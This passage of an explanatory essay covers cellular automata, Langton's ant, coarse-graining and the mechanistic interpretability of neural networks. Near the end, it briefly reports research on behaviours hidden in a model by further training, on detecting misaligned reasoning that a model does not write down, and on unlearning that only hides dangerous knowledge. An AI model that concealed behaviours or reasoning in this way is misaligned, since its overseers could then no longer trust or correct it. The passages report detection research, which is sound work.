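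Both systems depend on knowing what each gate does. When Efe and colleagues disguised the gate types in a circuit of just 43 gates, 379 interpretations remained possible after testing. A proof could then show only that the code matched the interpretation the researchers had assumed. LOCA would also need adapting for the 6502, because it handles only circuits with a single clock and the 6502 uses a two-phase clock.

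## Cellular automata: exact rules and the search for shortcuts

People who take the 6502 apart know there is an explanation to find, because the engineers who designed the chip could explain it. Some cellular automata may have no such explanation. Their rules are exact and very short, but running them may be the quickest way to learn what they do. If such simple rules can lack a short explanation, a trained neural network might lack one too.

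A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, according to the same rule. John von Neumann and Stanisław Ulam introduced the idea in the 1940s as a way of simulating self-reproduction. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row and each is black (1) or white (0). A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a complete rule is a table with eight entries:

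| Left, middle and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell next, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle cell next, Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle cell next, Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 256 such tables, known as the elementary rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight entries as a binary number, so 01011010 is Rule 90.

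### Rule 90 and its shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. This operation is called exclusive-or, or XOR, and its symbol is $\oplus$. If $x_i(t)$ is the colour of cell $i$ at step $t$, then

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i-1}(t) \oplus x_{i+1}(t)$$

Applying the rule twice gives

$$x_i(t+2) = x_{i-2}(t) \oplus x_i(t) \oplus x_i(t) \oplus x_{i+2}(t) = x_{i-2}(t) \oplus x_{i+2}(t)$$

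because anything XORed with itself is 0. The two-step rule has the same form as the original, so the same cancellation gives a four-step rule, then an eight-step rule and so on. Whenever the number of steps $n$ is a power of two,

$$x_i(n) = x_{i-n}(0) \oplus x_{i+n}(0)$$

Finding the colour of one cell at step 1,024 by following the rule directly takes $1{,}024^2$, or about a million, updates: 2,047 cells at the first step, 2,045 at the next and so on down to one. (Skipping the cells that cannot affect the answer saves about half of them.) The shortcut needs a single XOR of two starting cells. Other step numbers take a few jumps. For example, step 1,000 takes six, because 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, and the cell's colour depends on $2^6 = 64$ starting cells.

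Rule 90 therefore has an explanation that meets the foresight, intervention and irrelevance tests. Of the 2,049 starting cells close enough to affect a given cell at step 1,024, only two do. Changing one starting cell changes exactly two cells at that step, whatever the colours of the other starting cells.

### Rule 30

Rule 30 differs from Rule 90 in only two of the eight entries. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the left, middle and right cells, the new colour is $a \oplus (b \text{ or } c)$, which is the same as

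$$a \oplus b \oplus c \oplus bc$$

Because of the product $bc$, the effect of changing one cell depends on another cell's value, and the terms no longer cancel neatly when the rule is applied repeatedly. Written in terms of the starting cells, Rule 90's formula has two terms after one step and two after two steps, while Rule 30's grows from four terms to ten.

The difference soon shows in the number of black cells that grow from a single one:

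| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Rule 30 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

For Rule 90, the number of black cells at a given step is 2 raised to the number of 1s in the step number's binary form. Seven is 111 in binary, so step 7 has $2^3 = 8$ black cells. Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 30.

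Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered 30,000 dollars for answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below the single black one. Does it ever start to repeat? On average, are half of its cells black? Does finding its $n$th cell always take at least about $n$ units of computation? The column does not start repeating in its first billion steps, but it could later. Even if the answer to the third question is proven to be yes, a large shortcut could still exist, because running the rule to reach the $n$th cell takes about $n^2$ updates.

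Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column can stay one colour for ever if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells. Rule 90 does allow this when it starts with one black cell on each side of a white one. The pattern stays symmetrical, so the middle cell's two neighbours always match and it stays white. Condrey has not ruled out a column that eventually alternates between black and white, and the prize question about repetition remains open.

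Rule 30's pattern also has some regularity. The colours eventually repeat along any diagonal parallel to one of its edges. Nersissian (2026) proved in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* that the repeating sections grow without limit on diagonals further from the edge. This does not settle what happens in the central column, which crosses all these diagonals.

If a fair coin decides the colour of every starting cell, the question about averages is easy to answer. The left cell is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the other two, so the XOR in the rule produces each colour half the time. The new row is again a row of fair coin tosses, and the same argument applies to every later row. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) stresses that this result does not cover the particular start with a single black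 cell. As with gases, a fact can be easy to prove for typical starting states even when it is hard to prove for one specific state.

### Irreducibility and undecidability

In the 1980s Wolfram proposed, based on computer experiments, that most automata with complicated behaviour are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their state after $t$ steps with much less work than running them for $t$ steps. He also argued that such systems are common in nature, and that this explains why physicists struggle with complex systems. If he is right, physicists might have to give up looking for solvable models of these systems and run simulations instead. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), note that the definition of irreducibility is somewhat loose, partly because it is not always clear how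 to compare the work done by different kinds of computer.

Mathematicians have proved that a few automata can run any computer program. One is Rule 110, which produces small patterns that travel along the row and change when they collide. Matthew Cook showed that, with the right starting row, these collisions can carry out any program. Another is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a two-dimensional grid, in which a cell is alive at the next step if it has three live neighbours, or if it is already alive and has two.

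This ability makes some questions about their future undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers them correctly for every starting pattern. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. If one existed, a program could apply it to its own code and then do the opposite of what the procedure predicted. A Rule 110 row can run a program and produce a certain pattern only if the program stops, so a procedure that could always predict whether the pattern appears would solve Turing's problem.

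Undecidability and irreducibility are different properties. Anyone can find the state of Rule 110 after a million steps by running it, so only questions without a time limit can be undecidable. Israeli and Goldenfeld treat the two properties as equivalent "for lack of a better choice", but this obscures the question that matters for Rule 30, which is how much computation it takes to predict the state at a given step.

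Undecidability also leaves many particular questions easy to answer. A completely white row stays white under Rule 110, for example. Some facts even hold for every starting row. The pattern 01010 can never appear after the start, as anyone can check from the table by working from left to right:

1. A cell becomes 0 only if the three cells that determine it are 000, 100 or 111.
2. If the first 0 comes from 000 or 100, the next three cells begin with 00 and must be 001 to give a 1. The three after that begin with 01, which always gives 1, so the third digit cannot be 0.
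3. If the first 0 comes from 111, the next three digits must come from 110, 100 and 001. The last digit's three cells then begin with 01 and again give 1 instead of 0.

This short argument settles a question about infinitely many starting rows of an automaton that can run any program.

### Langton's ant

Christopher Langton introduced another simple system in 1986. An ant moves around an infinite grid of black and white cells. It turns right on a white cell and left on a black cell, then changes the cell's colour and moves one cell forward.

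From an all-white grid, the ant's path is symmetrical for about 500 steps, then looks erratic until about step 10,000. After that, the ant repeats a cycle of 104 moves that takes it diagonally away from the start, leaving a regular track called the highway. Here the simulation proves that the highway continues forever, because after each cycle the ant faces the same local pattern with only white cells ahead. But it does not explain why the ant starts building a highway.

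According to *Ants on the highway* (2024), the highway seems to appear in every simulation that starts with a finite number of black cells, usually after 1,000 to 100,000 steps. *How Long Can The Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) reports that, as of mid-2026, nobody had proved that it always appears from such a start.

The simulations are weaker evidence than they seem, because some similar ants don't always build highways. Lutfalla (2025), in *Sideways on the highways*, studied ants on grids with more than two colours, where each colour makes the ant turn either left or right. Two of these ants build highways from some finite starting patterns but behave differently when started from others.

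Mathematicians have proved that the ant never stays within a finite area. Because it turns at every step, it alternates between horizontal and vertical moves, so it enters any given cell either always horizontally or always vertically. If it stayed within a finite area, it would visit some cells infinitely often. One of these cells is the rightmost in the highest row that contains any. After some time, the ant no longer visits the cell above this one or the cell to its right. If it enters this cell horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn every time. But it changes the cell's colour on each visit, so its next turn there must be to the left. Entering vertically leads to the same contradiction.

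The ant can also run any program if the grid starts with a suitable pattern. *Complexity of Langton's Ant* points out that if the highway always appears from finite patterns, every question about such patterns is decidable, because one could run the ant until the highway began and then easily predict the rest. Undecidable questions would then arise only for grids with infinitely many cells of each colour.

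### Coarse descriptions

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether an automaton that is hard to predict cell by cell might still be predictable in outline. They first reported their results in 2004, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. Their method resembles the block method for magnets:

1. Divide the row into blocks of $N$ cells.
2. Choose a colour for each possible block. For example, a block might count as black if all its cells are black, and otherwise as white.
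3. Check whether the colours of three neighbouring blocks always determine the colour of the middle block $N$ steps later.
4. If they do, the results form the table of a coarser automaton. If not, try other colours or another block size.

Physicists usually choose coarse variables by intuition and accept approximate results. Israeli and Goldenfeld instead searched for choices that worked exactly. For blocks of four cells, there are 65,534 ways to give each possible block one of two colours so that both colours occur, and Israeli and Goldenfeld could test them all. For blocks of six, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, so for larger blocks they used a method that starts by merging two kinds of block and then makes any further merges that the first one requires.

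Their best example among the elementary rules is Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. It turns a cell black only if the three cells that determine it are 111, 100 or 001. Working through the possibilities, as for Rule 110, shows that three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. A block of three is therefore completely black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were completely black at the start. This is Rule 128 applied to blocks instead of cells, since under Rule 128 a cell turns black only if it and both its neighbours were black.

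The coarse rule correctly predicts that large black regions shrink and disappear, but it loses everything else, including the irregular pattern that makes Rule 146 interesting. A small change inside a block that counts as white can affect more and more of the detailed pattern without changing the coarse description.

Coarse descriptions of other rules keep more of what matters. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and counting the cars in each pair gives a three-colour automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

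Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. This count makes the automata look simpler than they are, because any exact description that discarded some information counted as a success. For Rule 110, they reduced the 64 kinds of six-cell block to 63, and eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 kinds of 12-cell block. They also reduced Rule 110 to Rule 0, under which every cell turns white, by colouring a five-cell block black only if it is 01010. That coarse description is perfectly predictable, but it shows only that 01010 never comes back.

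They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because scientists usually want only coarse information. They are right in principle. In an artificial example of theirs, each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128, so anyone who needs only the digits can ignore the letters, which are the undecidable part. But their results do not show that a useful coarse description always exists. Nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible, and the coarse versions of Rule 110 either save little work or give almost no information.

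A 14-colour automaton that can run any program gave a better result. Its coarse version tracks three kinds of long-lasting structure and ignores the rest. However, the automaton's inventors had left part of its rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found this coarse version after filling the gaps with a rule that leaves cells unchanged.

The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them obtained by swapping left and right or black and white. Rule 154 behaves simply, so failing to find a coarse description is not good evidence that a rule is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they simply lacked the computing power to try larger blocks. They also looked only for coarse rules that are never wrong, so Rule 30 could still have a useful approximate description.

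## Trained neural networks: what reading the weights has and has not explained

A trained neural network follows exact rules, as a cellular automaton does. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The network's developers know its architecture and every weight. They can record every activation, they usually have the training data and the training code, and they can change any number and run the network again as often as they like. Nobody has had this much access to a worm, a fly or a protein. (Outsiders have it only for models whose developers publish the weights.)

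Researchers have the same access to the 6502, but engineers designed that chip. A training program, not an engineer, sets a network's weights, starting from random values and gradually adjusting them to reduce the network's errors.

### Short code, long product

Konrad Kording, who had studied the 6502, later discussed this difference with Timothy Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand this code well enough to teach it. Training then produces millions of weights, and nobody could explain from those weights how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

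Lillicrap and Kording suspect that many trained networks have no compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. Much of what people know also consists of separate facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that has learned millions of such facts has to store them somewhere. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks and brains learn. They also doubt that a few coarse variables will ever describe a brain as pressure and temperature describe a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of old experiences.

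This is a good argument against finding a short description of everything a network does, but a weaker one against explaining how the network does it. A network might store countless facts using a few mechanisms that people can understand, just as anyone can learn to look up a name in a telephone directory whose contents can't be compressed into a rule. The training code also leaves many what-if questions open, such as which answers would change if someone removed a particular neuron. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

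### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers have found such a description for one small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 is 17 past a full turn. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but learned to answer the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

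The weights made sense once the group broke them down into waves of different frequencies. The network represents a number $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle. To add $b$, it has to turn the point by a further $wb$, which it can do with two school identities:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

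$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct, but some wrong answers score almost as high. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows some scores for 60 + 70, assuming all five count equally.

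| Answer | Score with $k = 14$ only | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer does better than 33, so five waves leave a wide margin where one leaves almost none.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by changing the network. When they deleted every frequency except the five from its output, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70%. When they removed the ten signals that carry the sines and cosines for those frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. They also used the account to track learning. The rotation mechanism grew steadily for thousands of passes while answers to new pairs stayed poor, and these answers improved suddenly only as the memorised solution faded. But they could not predict when the sudden improvement would happen.

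Later researchers revised a step in the middle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named this method the clock, and reported that similar networks often use another, the pizza. Instead of multiplying sines and cosines, these networks average the two points on the circle:

$$\frac{\cos wa + \cos wb}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}$$

The sines follow the same pattern. The averaged point lies at half the required angle, or exactly opposite it, and doubling the angle gives the right sum in both cases. If the two original points are opposite each other, their average is the centre of the circle, which gives no information about the sum, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the doubling step in the pizza account had been established only by trying every input, and then examines how the neurons carry it out.

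Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then examined hundreds of networks trained to add modulo 59. They also found the averaged points in the first layer of networks thought to use the clock method, and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two methods as versions of one procedure. If this holds for the network trained on 113, the original explanation was right about the five frequencies and the rotations but wrong about the multiplication step. The original formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output and passed its ablation tests, so neither kind of evidence guarantees that every step is right.

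The frequencies a network adopts depend on its random starting weights, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that the preference for single frequencies has exceptions in a network with one neuron.

Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed much messier because they appeared to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been using the wrong waves. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3: $2 = 3^2$, $6 = 3^3$ and $5 = 3^5$. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 and get $3^5$, or 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, the same weights used only a few frequencies, and the network turned out to multiply by adding exponents.

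### Why language models resist direct reading

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Every layer reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 256 dimensions can hold only 256 directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in it typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or a sixteenth. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, as long as few are active at once. Researchers call this superposition.

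The crosstalk also affects the weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer model at Anthropic with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers. If $e_i$ is the list for token $i$ and $u_j$ the list the model uses to score token $j$ as the next one, the direct effect of $i$ on $j$ is

$$V_{ij} = e_i \cdot u_j$$

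The model calculates about 16.8 million such effects from only 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set each effect separately, and a change that improves one prediction also alters others. The group called the products virtual weights and listed them for every part of the model. The model's 2.9 million parameters yielded about 331 million virtual weights.

For example, the model correctly predicts that "E" comes after "IN" at the end of ACETYLCHOLINE. Yet the largest direct effect of "IN" is to favour "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The group calls a virtual weight like this an interference weight, because it does nothing useful or even makes predictions worse. The model still predicts correctly because other paths outweigh it. Someone who read the weights from largest to smallest would start with a connection that has no purpose.

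Turner and colleagues measured how much a virtual weight changes the model's predictions and whether the change improves them. They then removed the weights with the smallest effect on predictions.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number left | Typical drop in the probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.01% |
| 30% | 99 million | 1% |
| 15% | 50 million | 7% |

Most virtual weights are therefore nearly irrelevant, but even the smallest of these versions has 17 times as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters. In a random sample, about half of the weights helped predictions at least slightly. The group estimates that 2.4% of them provide 90% of the total help, which would still leave about 8 million to interpret in a one-layer model. They think choosing better units is more promising than finding a better way to filter the weights.

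The experiment also shows that the weights alone are not enough to identify interference. The "utions" weight looks like any other large weight, and the group had to check the training text to learn that it was useless.

### Feature dictionaries and their faults

To separate features, researchers usually train a second network to reconstruct the first one's activations from a dictionary, a long list of candidate features of which only a few may be active at a time. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small model, a rater scored the interpretability of neurons and dictionary features on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 because the rater could not guess what it did, and the median feature scored 12.

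But a dictionary describes an approximation of the model. The one Turner and colleagues used left part of the activity unexplained, and several of its features still mixed unrelated meanings. A dictionary may also miss features that matter. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute a simple property and a complicated property of its input, and it learned both perfectly. The simple property accounted for over half of the variation in the activations just before the output, and the complicated one for about 5%. A method optimised to reproduce as much variation as possible will probably favour the simple property.

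It is also doubtful that each direction has one meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it to the activations. He also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task when used alone, but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. Steering a model successfully is therefore weak evidence that researchers have found a concept it uses. Hewitt searched for these directions deliberately, so his results do not measure how often such cases arise in normal use.

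### The return to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata looked at each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things came to do so in small steps. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as a single job.

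A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested neurons in a larger Qwen model. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that would activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions work best for strong activations, so they may miss part of what a neuron does.

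In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied which inputs activate it. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the Gospel of John. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This explains part of the old disagreement, since a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have a consistent effect.

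Interference weights would remain even if neurons had no superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that models compress features in the residual stream but not in neurons. Evidence from Anthropic's tiny model fits this proposal well, because the path from "IN" to "utions" runs through the residual stream without passing through any neuron. Researchers might therefore label every neuron and still be misled by the connections between them.

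The number of neurons involved in each prediction is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), published under the pseudonym inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so a full account of a single prediction involves far more parts in the largest model.

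### What tracing explains in large models

Naming the parts of a model does not explain how they produce an answer. Anthropic (2025) introduced a way to trace this, called circuit tracing, which works on one prompt at a time so that interference weights between inactive features play no part:

1. Researchers find the features that are active on the prompt.
2. They calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the output, and remove the weakest links.
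3. They suppress or replace features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

For example, Anthropic's researchers asked a model to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The diagram ran from Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step that did not appear in its output.

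The team reported in 2025 that such diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had chosen to try. Even a successful diagram omits part of the computation. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method.

Ablation has given mixed results for factual knowledge. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. As with the chip, if switching off one part has no effect, that proves little. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people can still read how the model recalls it. In Part 2 of their study, an auditor also used neurons to help find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a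 model forget dangerous knowledge appeared only to hide it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. They found a small set of these concepts, which the model can report and use flexibly in its reasoning. By changing them, the researchers could study reasoning that does not appear in the output. A much larger amount of automatic processing happens outside this set.

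None of these figures gives the share of a large model's behaviour that researchers can explain. A researcher could know the main function of 90% of neurons and still be unable to explain most answers, because they depend on how thousands of neurons act together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-standing aim of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. The team now focuses on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Lindsey mainly cites the urgency of these problems, so the change does not show that full decomposition is impossible.

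### Can a language model read the weights?

An AI may be able to make sense of millions of weights even if people cannot. Takehi and colleagues reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could look at the weights of a small game-playing network and name the game. The model also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested whether a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, could read weights. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude all the weights as text. Claude had no tools and could not run the networks. The table shows its answers for several networks.

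| What the network classified | Claude's answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos of animals and vehicles | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, with the outputs reordered | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, with the weights scrambled | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits | 80% |
| Photos of fast food | CIFAR-10 | 45% |
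| Satellite images | CIFAR-10 animals | 70% |

Claude did extract some correct information. Some averages stored in the networks start at 1 and keep nine tenths of their old value at each update. From values near $0.9^3$, or 0.729, Claude correctly inferred that one network had stopped training after about three updates. In the reordered network, it correctly grouped outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which were the vehicles. But it named the outputs according to the usual order of CIFAR-10, and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. In the satellite network, which was 99.57% accurate, it correctly linked a green feature to one output but called that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

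Ahmed concludes that Claude combined accurate local arithmetic with memories of famous datasets, and finds no evidence that Claude followed signals through the middle layers. Most conditions ran only once, and tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be infeasible for any reader. The results also don't refute the report on GPT-6 Astra, which concerned a different model and, in its game experiment, used a prompt that explained what each input meant.

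The weights do not contain the names of the classes. A reader has to infer them from the patterns that activate each output or get them from another source, as people who study the 6502 do with the meaning of a binary number. The LOCA system did better on circuits because a checker rejected its wrong answers. A language model with tools could similarly test an image network on pictures of frogs and trees to see which activate the output.

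## Proposals for what interpretability should add to the weights

An image network's weights don't include the word "frog", so someone who uses that word to explain the network has to get it from another source. Researchers disagree about what else people need to explain a network. Some propose laws of training or rules for discarding detail, both modelled on physics. Others want a strict test of whether a simple algorithm describes what a network does, and some think complete explanations are the wrong goal.

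### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call for a theory of how training produces the weights. They call it learning mechanics and model it on physics, especially statistical mechanics. It would predict aggregate quantities, such as a network's error, without following individual weights.

One of their examples concerns sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in the direction where it curves most. Near the bottom of a valley with sharpness $S$, the loss at distance $x$ from the lowest point is about $\tfrac{1}{2}Sx^2$ above the minimum, so its slope is $Sx$. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves the weights down the slope by a step proportional to the learning rate $\eta$:

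$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \eta S x = (1-\eta S)\,x$$

With $\eta = 0.02$, a sharpness of 90 multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by −0.8 at each step, so the weights jump from side to side but get closer to the bottom. With a sharpness of 110, the factor is −1.2 and the jumps grow. The boundary between shrinking and growing jumps is $S = 2/\eta$, which is 100 here.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several networks using the whole dataset at every step. For every learning rate $\eta$ they chose, sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there. Later researchers explained that sharpness levels off because the growing jumps push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers sharpness until the jumps shrink again. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks to begin with. The law still does well on the intervention test, since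 halving the learning rate should make sharpness level off at twice the value, but it doesn't explain what the network has learned.

Simon and colleagues also look for cases they can solve exactly, as Onsager did for magnets. One is a network whose layers only multiply by their weights. In the simplest version, the product $u$ of two weights has to match the strength $s$ of a pattern in the data. If the weights start out equal and small, then

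$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

Suppose a network learns two such patterns independently, with strengths 4 and 1, and each $u$ starts at 0.001. After two units of time it has learned almost all of the strong pattern but only 5% of the weak one. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler patterns first.

Infinite limits have had the most practical success. Theorists worked out how the learning rate should change with a layer's width by studying networks with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Developers can now tune a small network and use the same settings for a large one, although the theory doesn't fully explain why this works at the widths they use. Scaling laws, in which a model's error falls as a power of the compute, data or parameters used, are harder to explain, and nobody can reliably predict their exponents in realistic settings. Physicists had a similar problem with magnets before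 the 1970s.

Many theorists assume that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues say that finding a general benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way would refute this assumption and count against part of their programme. They also accept that their theory is too low-level to explain what a network's features mean, but they hope to work out when interpretability researchers may assume that features are directions, or that only a few are active at once.

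### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues want to adapt the renormalisation group, which physicists used to find out which details of a magnet do not matter. They hope to guarantee that, given a coarse description of a network, changing the discarded details cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. An auditor could then safely ignore those details. Feature dictionaries offer no such guarantee. Researchers can measure how much of a network's activity a dictionary fails to reconstruct, but not the largest effect the missing part could have on behaviour.

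The main obstacle is that networks have no given notion of distance. In a magnet, position determines which spins form a block. But shuffling the neurons in a network layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change any output, so a block of neighbouring neurons is an arbitrary group.

Greenspan and colleagues suggest several substitutes for distance. Some image generators start from noise and remove it in steps, so the amount of noise gives a scale on which overall composition is coarser than texture. In a language model, the scale could be the length of text over which something stays the same, which makes topic coarser than grammar. The size of a feature dictionary might also work, since a feature for scientists in a small dictionary can split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger one. Nobody knows which of these, if any, matches the structure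 that training produces.

Small effects can also add up. Suppose an analyst discards 10,000 components, each of which can move an output by at most 0.001. If their effects have random signs, the total is typically about 0.1, but if an unusual input gives them all the same sign, it can reach 10. A bound that holds for typical inputs could be wrong by a factor of 100 for that one. Greenspan and colleagues would prefer strict bounds but consider probabilistic ones more achievable. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, a term from physics for quantities that shrink at every step of coarse-graining but still affect the large-scale result.

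The group proposes, as future work, to build a toy model that shows how features combine across scales, and then a general tool for real networks. A scheme for discarding supposedly irrelevant parts would fail if discarding them changed the behaviour being studied. The whole idea would be in more serious doubt if every scheme failed even on artificial data with a known hierarchy, where the results can be checked.

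### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, which comes from the mathematics of cause and effect, avoids the problem of distance and makes Woodward's what-if standard precise. Under this approach, an algorithm is a faithful summary of a network if each change to the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network with the same effect.

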